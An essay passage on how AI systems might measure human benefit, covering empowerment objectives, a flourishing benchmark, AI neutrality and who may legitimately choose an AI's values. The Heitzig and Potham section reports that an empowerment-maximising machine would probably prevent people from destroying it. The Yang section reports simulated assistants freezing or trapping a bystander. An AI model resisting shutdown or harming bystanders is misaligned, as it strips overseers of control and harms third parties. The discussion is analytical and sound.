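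They also tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players prepared the dishes. In a cramped kitchen it scored about 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 5 with the old one. In a ring-shaped kitchen the scores were closer, at 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. No people took part, and a high score in a game with a single shared aim does not show that the method would suit people whose aims differ.

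Myers and colleagues also connected empowerment with what people want by proving that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states of the world, so a person is as likely to want a particular box in a particular corner as to want to see their grandchildren. This assumption may be adequate for a grid of blocks, but it is a strange description of what people want.

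Effective empowerment has a further difficulty with Ruth because it depends on her present behaviour, and she no longer sets out for choir practice. An assistant that learned from what she does would get little reward for making it possible for her to attend again. The original formula would at least count the choir's meeting place among the places she could reach, along with every other place in town.

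Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help programmers. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over the result. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation of an existing program is. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to fill in the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

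In simulations with another language model as the programmer, this raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent, compared with an assistant trained more conventionally on the same programs. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used both the new assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions. 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the new one more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

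These are good results for a programming tool. But the new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, down from 333, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked it mainly because it interrupted them less. The method also assumes that predictable actions are the ones a person least needs to do themselves. Ellis and colleagues expect it to be useful for writing, and for agents that carry out predictable actions on someone's behalf. But a monk copying out a psalm by hand would want to write every word himself, even though both he and the assistant could predict them all.

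### When help for one person costs another

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms. The assistant can do this without intending to harm the rest of the staff, because its objective does not account for their lost flexibility.

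To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that could block the way. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left her with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. Each row of the table shows how often this happened in 100 grids.

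| What the assistant could do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on inferred goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander by standing on her goal. Others left her trapped in a corner because freeing her did not help the user. Assistants trained on inferred goals often froze her when she moved near the user. Those trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze her, because their calculations already treated her movements as random. The 27 per cent figure therefore partly reflects how the researchers modelled the bystander, and does not show that the assistants gave any weight to her options.

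Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids, an assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and acknowledge that there is no established answer about whom to put first. A better metric would not settle this question, because it concerns how to distribute empowerment between people.

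### An axiom called "Neutrality"

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to bring empowerment closer to Sen. They measure a person's power by her ability to achieve possible goals, where a goal is any set of states she might want the world to be in. For each goal *g*, *C(g)* is the probability that she would achieve it if she had it, reduced for delay. With the setting they favour, her power in bits is

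*power = log₂ (the sum of C(g)² over all possible goals)*

Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Leaving delay aside, four goals that each have an even chance of success contribute 4 × ¼ = 1 to the sum, the same as one certain goal.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, including one they call "Neutrality". It requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals she can achieve with what probability, not on which goals they are. If Ruth can no longer go to church but can now choose her washing powder just as reliably, her power is unchanged. The axiom is neutral in that it favours no goal over another, but the resulting metric still fails on neutrality of ranking, because nearly everyone, including people who never go to church, would say that Ruth had lost something.

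In a footnote, they object that London and Heidari's alternative requires an AI to understand a great deal about what things mean to people, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Their own approach still needs a set of possible goals, which they hope a system could derive from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. They warn that a badly chosen set could produce "wishful thinking". They also suggest giving more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. That would protect Ruth's churchgoing in a religious town, but it might do little for the bell-ringers.

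Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power using a formula that strongly protects those with the least. Suppose four people can each choose between two goals. At one setting of the formula, if an AI takes that choice away from one of them, no increase in the other three people's power can make up for it. This is a distributive rule, and they present it as a deliberate choice that designers can adjust.

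The paper is theoretical, but it works out how a machine with this objective would behave in simple cases. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably prevent them from destroying it, since they would then permanently lose its help. It would also ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, because the delay leaves the choice open to the person for longer, but it would eventually obey.

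That caution would prevent many accidents, but some of people's most important choices close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can no longer travel as freely. They say an assistant should not obstruct such a decision, but rewarding it for keeping options open gives it a reason to. The woman who wants to bind herself by a vow for life would have the same problem with her assistant, even though giving up options is the purpose of her vow.

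### A benchmark with faith in it

Other researchers score AI models against an explicit account of the good life. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on seven dimensions: happiness, health of body and mind, a sense of purpose, good character, close relationships, secure finances, and faith or spirituality. The technology company Gloo directed the work, with a data firm and contributors from Biblica, a Bible society.

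The first six dimensions come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. Its director, Tyler VanderWeele, chose five of them because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability because it helps people keep the others. VanderWeele regarded belonging to a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education, and did not make it a separate dimension. Gloo and the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, added it as one.

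Hilliard and colleagues cite Barna's finding that people with an active church life tend to flourish more in other respects. This is a reason to regard faith as a means to the other six dimensions, as VanderWeele did. If such a correlation were enough to make faith a dimension, marriage could have been an eighth. Their better argument is that for many believers communion with God is central to what flourishing means. The monk would agree and would find a benchmark without faith badly incomplete, but an atheist would disagree and could point out that faith is not something nearly everyone wants for its own sake.

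The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Some have correct answers, while others describe realistic situations and ask for advice. Language models instructed to act as experts in each dimension mark the advice on any dimension they judge relevant, so an answer about money can also gain or lose marks for character or meaning. A model's overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any dimension more than an ordinary average does.

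The seventh dimension, faith, can change which model ranks higher. If one model scored 80 on everything except faith, where it scored 40, and another scored 75 on all seven dimensions, their geometric means would be 72.5 and 75, and the second would rank higher. Without faith, the means would be 80 and 75, and the first would rank higher. The best of the 28 models that Hilliard and colleagues tested scored 72 out of 100, and the models did worst on faith, character and meaning. A developer who wanted a higher score would have a clear incentive to make its model talk more helpfully about God.

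Hilliard and colleagues hope their dimensions can achieve broad consensus across cultures and religions, but say the dimensions may not apply equally well in every culture. The benchmark measures the quality of answers, not what happens to the people who receive them. A model could therefore score well on close relationships even if its users saw less of their friends.

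## Whether an AI can benefit everyone without taking a side

No version of the Flourishing AI Benchmark would satisfy both the monk and an atheist. Their disagreement illustrates a general argument that an AI meant to benefit everyone has to take sides about how to live.

1. Such an AI must sometimes choose between helping people in different respects.
2. To choose for the sake of benefit, it must rank the options by how much good they would do.
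3. Reasonable conceptions of the good rank those options differently.
4. So the AI's ranking contradicts some reasonable conception of the good.
5. To contradict a conception of the good is to take a side.

Suppose Ruth and Tomas's council hands its last grant to an AI system and tells it to do whatever benefits residents most. The system can buy either the hearing aids or the welding course. Some residents think company matters most in life and others think work does, so ranking either option higher will contradict one group, and ranking them equal will contradict both. The conclusion, step four, follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

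### Letting each user decide

The simplest way for an AI to avoid taking a side is to let each person choose how it helps them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, but in a "user-authored" way. One person could pick a system that just follows instructions, while another could authorise one that holds her to her long-term goals.

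In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things that an AI might follow, including a person's instructions and a person's objective interests. A system that followed the instructions of Rawls's man who counts blades of grass would help him count, while one that pursued his interests might keep suggesting that he contact his family. Gabriel notes that on some philosophers' accounts of rationality, it is irrational to devote one's life to counting grass at the expense of health and relationships. If the man can choose the system that follows his instructions, its makers do not have to decide whether those accounts are right.

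This works well for an adult who knows what he wants and affects nobody else. But few people will describe their conception of the good before asking for help with a letter, so most will get the default the makers chose. Gabriel expects that advanced systems will often have to make sound decisions by default because they work too fast for anyone to direct them. He quotes Sen to point out that learning from people's behaviour instead would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. If Ruth's assistant mentions hearing aids, it treats her as having lost something worth recovering, and if it doesn't, she may never find out that she could go back. Mentioning them once seems the better default, but it relies on the judgement that hearing other people is usually good for a person.

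Children cannot yet form their own idea of flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which a parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. The farming parents might buy one that taught Eli arithmetic, scripture and animal husbandry. If Eli asks his tutor what people outside the community believe, the tutor must either answer him or put him off. His parents' choice affects his life as well as theirs, and a company that sells the package has accepted their view that they should make it.

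Other people's interests create a similar difficulty. If Ruth and Tomas each had an assistant that was perfectly loyal to their values, both assistants would apply for the same grant. The person or machine choosing between the applications could not leave the decision to each user.

### Ranking only what is better in every respect

An AI could rank one option above another only when it is better in some respect and worse in none. This rule, called dominance, needs no weights, so it cannot favour companionship over work. But it can seldom rank two options. If people's levels of Nussbaum's ten capabilities were unrelated to each other, dominance would rank only 1 pair of people in 512.

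That figure assumes that there are no ties and that we draw both people at random from the same population. On any one dimension, the first person has a 1/2 chance of being ahead, so her chance of being ahead on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The second person has the same chance. They cannot both be ahead on everything, so we add the two chances to get 1/512. With only two dimensions, the figure would be 1/2.

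In practice the dimensions are correlated, because disadvantages tend to go together. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all ten dimensions, such as the effect of family wealth, and a part specific to that dimension, and that all these parts are independent and have the same distribution. The correlation between any two dimensions is then 0.5. The first person is ahead on everything if her lead in the common part is greater than her shortfall in each of the ten specific parts, counting a lead as a negative shortfall. The common lead and the ten shortfalls are independent and have the same distribution, so each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest, and her chance is 1/11. The second person has the same chance, so the chance that one of them is ahead on everything is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Correlation therefore lets dominance rank far more pairs of people, but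 more than four in five pairs remain unranked.

Even 18 per cent is probably too high for an AI that gives advice. People rarely ask for help in choosing between two options when one is better in every way. They ask about a promotion that would mean less time with their children, or about two uses of the same money. By dominance, a ramp that helps Nadia and leaves nobody worse off is an improvement, but dominance does not rank her ramp against Ruth's hearing aids. If officials fill the gaps with each person's own priorities, the ranking can be circular, as Ana and Ben's was.

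The system might draw lots instead. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on the moral importance of randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A weighted lottery would give Tomas some chance even if Ruth's claim were stronger. But setting the odds at, say, 60 to 40 requires a metric for how strong the claims are. An equal lottery needs no metric, but it would give a claim to a hearing aid the same chance as a claim to a new doorbell.

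Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is stronger. If the council's system declines to choose between the residents, the grant may go to the one with more friends on the council.

### Confining the metric to severe deprivation

The argument has a gap. An AI must sometimes rank options, and reasonable people disagree about how to rank some options, but the AI may never have to rank the disputed ones. Designers could try to ensure this by having the AI judge benefit only where people are starving, in agony or in danger of violence.

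Gabriel partly supports this idea. He thinks most people accept certain core elements of well-being, and that many traditions have found their own reasons to endorse human rights. Laukkonen and colleagues add that avoiding harm is easier to justify than promoting a good life, whatever values people hold. An AI that ranks rescuing a family from a flood above repainting the town hall contradicts no reasonable conception of the good. Even the monk can agree, provided the AI distinguishes a man who has no food from one who is fasting.

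Reasonable people rank the options the same way in some important choices, but they can disagree even about severe deprivation. After a flood, an aid agency may have enough money to improve the survivors' shelter or to recover and bury the dead, but not both. Some families would accept another week in a leaking tent to have a funeral. If the agency's AI counts cold and hunger as deprivation but not the inability to bury one's relatives, it favours people who think the dead need nothing from us.

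Gabriel describes a related trade-off between rights. People widely support negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, but these give an AI no guidance beyond avoiding harm. Positive rights to goods and services would give it more guidance but have less support around the world. Similarly, a metric that covers only extreme deprivation can be close to neutral, but most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with extreme deprivation.

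### Giving neutral reasons

Defenders of liberal neutrality would deny that contradicting a conception of the good means taking a side. They ask only for neutrality of justification, and Rawls gave up neutrality of effect. Lowry points out in *Beyond Equality of What* that neutralists openly favour ways of life that respect other people's rights and strengthen democratic norms, so long as the reasons for doing so are neutral.

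An AI could follow their example. Suppose the council's system buys the hearing aids because residents voted for a published set of weights. The system has not judged Tomas's ambitions to be worth less than Ruth's, and he can accept the decision without accepting anyone's view of the good life.

Neutral reasons may be enough to decide who gets a grant, but, as with Ben's health and learning, they do not show that anyone is better off by his own standards. If the system later urged Tomas to return to full-time work for his own good, he could fairly complain that it had taken a side about his life with his father. It could instead tell him only that his score would rise, but then it would no longer be claiming to benefit him.

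An AI's reasons are also harder to establish than those of a council, which can record them in its minutes. Fisher and colleagues note that AI models pick up bias from their training data and from the people who rate their answers, often without anyone intending it. A company might have neutral reasons for the weights it published, but its model might still have learned from web pages to treat a career as more important than caring for a parent.

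### How close an AI could come

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, partly because holding that ideal already means affirming values such as tolerance, and because a position halfway between left and right is still a political position. But they borrow Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. For example, an AI might refuse to answer, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Each approach has drawbacks. A refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, while an answer that includes every reasonable view may be too long to use, and somebody must decide which views are reasonable.

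Some of these methods would suit a measure of benefit. The council's system could rank the two grants under several sets of weights and show residents all the results. If the hearing aids came first every time, the choice among those weights would not affect the ranking. If the results differed, residents would at least know which weights they were disagreeing about.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality in a way researchers can test. For each answer an AI might give on a divisive issue, they measure how much people on each side approve of it. They discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one the two sides approve of most equally.

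Suppose one answer scores 0.80 with supporters of a policy and 0.50 with opponents, a second scores 0.68 and 0.66, and a refusal to answer scores 0.30 with both. The refusal is ruled out, despite its equal scores, because the second answer pleases both sides more. Of the two remaining answers, the second is more neutral because its scores are closer together.

Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The best answer was most often a balanced one, with a short paragraph from each side's point of view. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent on average, and fell less than 10 per cent below their approval of answers that took their own side.

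This result is encouraging because it shows that people who disagree about an issue can agree about how an AI should discuss it. They may still disagree about how an AI should act, because the council can't give each resident the whole grant in the way that an answer can give each side a paragraph. If Ruth's and Tomas's supporters were asked to rate the system's explanation of its decision, both groups might approve. But the survey would have to treat them as the two sides, which would leave out a bell-ringer who wanted the money for something else.

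### Borrowing Rawls's justification

Rawls justified using primary goods without ranking ways of life, but the makers of an AI may not be able to use the same justification. In his essay for Sen and Williams, he limits primary goods to questions of justice about the basic structure, meaning a society's main political and economic institutions. He says that whether they suit other comparisons is a separate question.

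Rawls gives examples of decisions that call for standards other than an index of primary goods. We choose birthday gifts that we know will please people, drawing on intimate knowledge and shared experience. A doctor asks what would restore a patient to health and how urgent the treatment is. A teacher deciding how to guide a student may consider how conscientiously she has worked.

An AI assistant might help Ruth choose a present, explain her test results and tutor her grandson. In these roles it has no more need to measure people's advantage by primary goods than a friend, a doctor or a teacher has, so Rawls's case for that metric doesn't extend to most of what an assistant does.

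Perhaps the assistant should use the standard that fits its role. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss such a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and others, in which a tutor would follow the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator would be impartial. Designers would then not need a single measure of benefit for every role. But a general assistant often has to decide which role it is in. If Ruth mentions that she no longer goes out in the evenings, a doctor might suggest a hearing test, a friend might ask whether she minds, and a financial adviser might notice that she is saving money. To choose between these replies, the assistant must decide which kind of benefit matters most. People also disagree about the roles themselves, as the farming parents and the state of Wisconsin disagreed about what a teacher should prepare a child for.

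In a later essay, Gabriel argues that AI increasingly shapes the basic structure of society, and that norms of justice like Rawls's apply to it where it does. Those systems must then meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst off. The argument is convincing for software that helps decide who gets parole or a disability payment. It may also apply to an assistant that becomes common enough. If most children in a country learned from the same AI tutor, the tutor's standard for good progress would matter as much as a national curriculum.

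Even then, Rawls's metric would help with only some of the questions. It could show that poor families had less income to spend on tutors, or that a benefits system was denying people opportunities. But two children with equal shares of primary goods may receive very different educations, so the metric could not settle what the tutor should encourage a child to care about.

### Who could authorise the metric

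If an AI cannot avoid using some contested measure, its users may reasonably ask who had the right to choose it. At present, the company that trains the model often makes that choice. For instance, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends its AI to have. Publishing the document lets people criticise it but does not give them a vote. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), social media shows that companies cannot presume they are legitimate just because their products are useful.

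Gabriel anticipated this problem in 2020. He argued that even if we found the true moral theory, we could not expect to persuade everyone of it, and that building it into a powerful technology could become a form of domination. He therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles and considered three. The first is to look for principles that people around the world already share, such as human rights. The second is to ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The third is to combine people's opinions by voting or some other method.

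The veil is the most attractive of these in theory, and Gabriel suggests that people behind it might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people. But that distributive rule still needs a metric to identify who is worst off. People behind the veil would have to choose the metric too, and Rawls's attempt to choose one for them led to the disputes over the monk and Nadia.

Looking for existing agreement has a different weakness, because the agreement may be unrepresentative or only verbal. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. The largest share of the guidelines came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them. People also disagreed about what the principles meant. For example, half might think fairness concerns only procedures, while half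 think it includes who gains and who loses.

Companies have asked the public to help decide how AI models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a demographically representative group of a thousand people to draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its guidelines where respondents disagreed with it, though it rejected some proposals because of the risks. These are real attempts to share the decision, but a sample that represents one country's population does not represent another's, and a company that can reject proposals still makes the final decision.

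Governments have clearer authority over their own citizens. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends drawing on law because democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, open to public participation. Law could settle some questions about what an AI may do to people, but it rarely settles whether companionship matters more than work. Not every government consults its citizens, either. Chinese law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party, and Gabriel denies that merely governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how people there use AI. A model with users in many countries would also need either a different metric for each country or an authority above them all.

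Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that none of the leading alignment methods they consider (crowdsourced judgements, training on human feedback, and written constitutions) gives an AI's morally controversial outputs political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that these are ways of putting values into a machine, and that either experts or the public could choose those values. That is a fair correction, but someone must still choose the values.

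Steingrüber and Baum think that moral disagreement leaves a "justificatory gap". Since we cannot prove that an AI's values are correct, supporters of democratic alignment hope to justify them by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough, and suggest combining public participation with expert judgement and safeguards against monopoly. Some people could also accept that a vote was fair and still think its result was wrong. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also argues that agreement on a procedure cannot fully resolve the alignment problem.

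The safeguards against monopoly may matter as much as the vote. If Ruth dislikes her assistant's idea of what is good for her, she can switch as long as others offer a different one, so the first company's lack of authority over her does little harm. She cannot switch to another council, so the council's system needs authority from her fellow residents much more than her assistant does.
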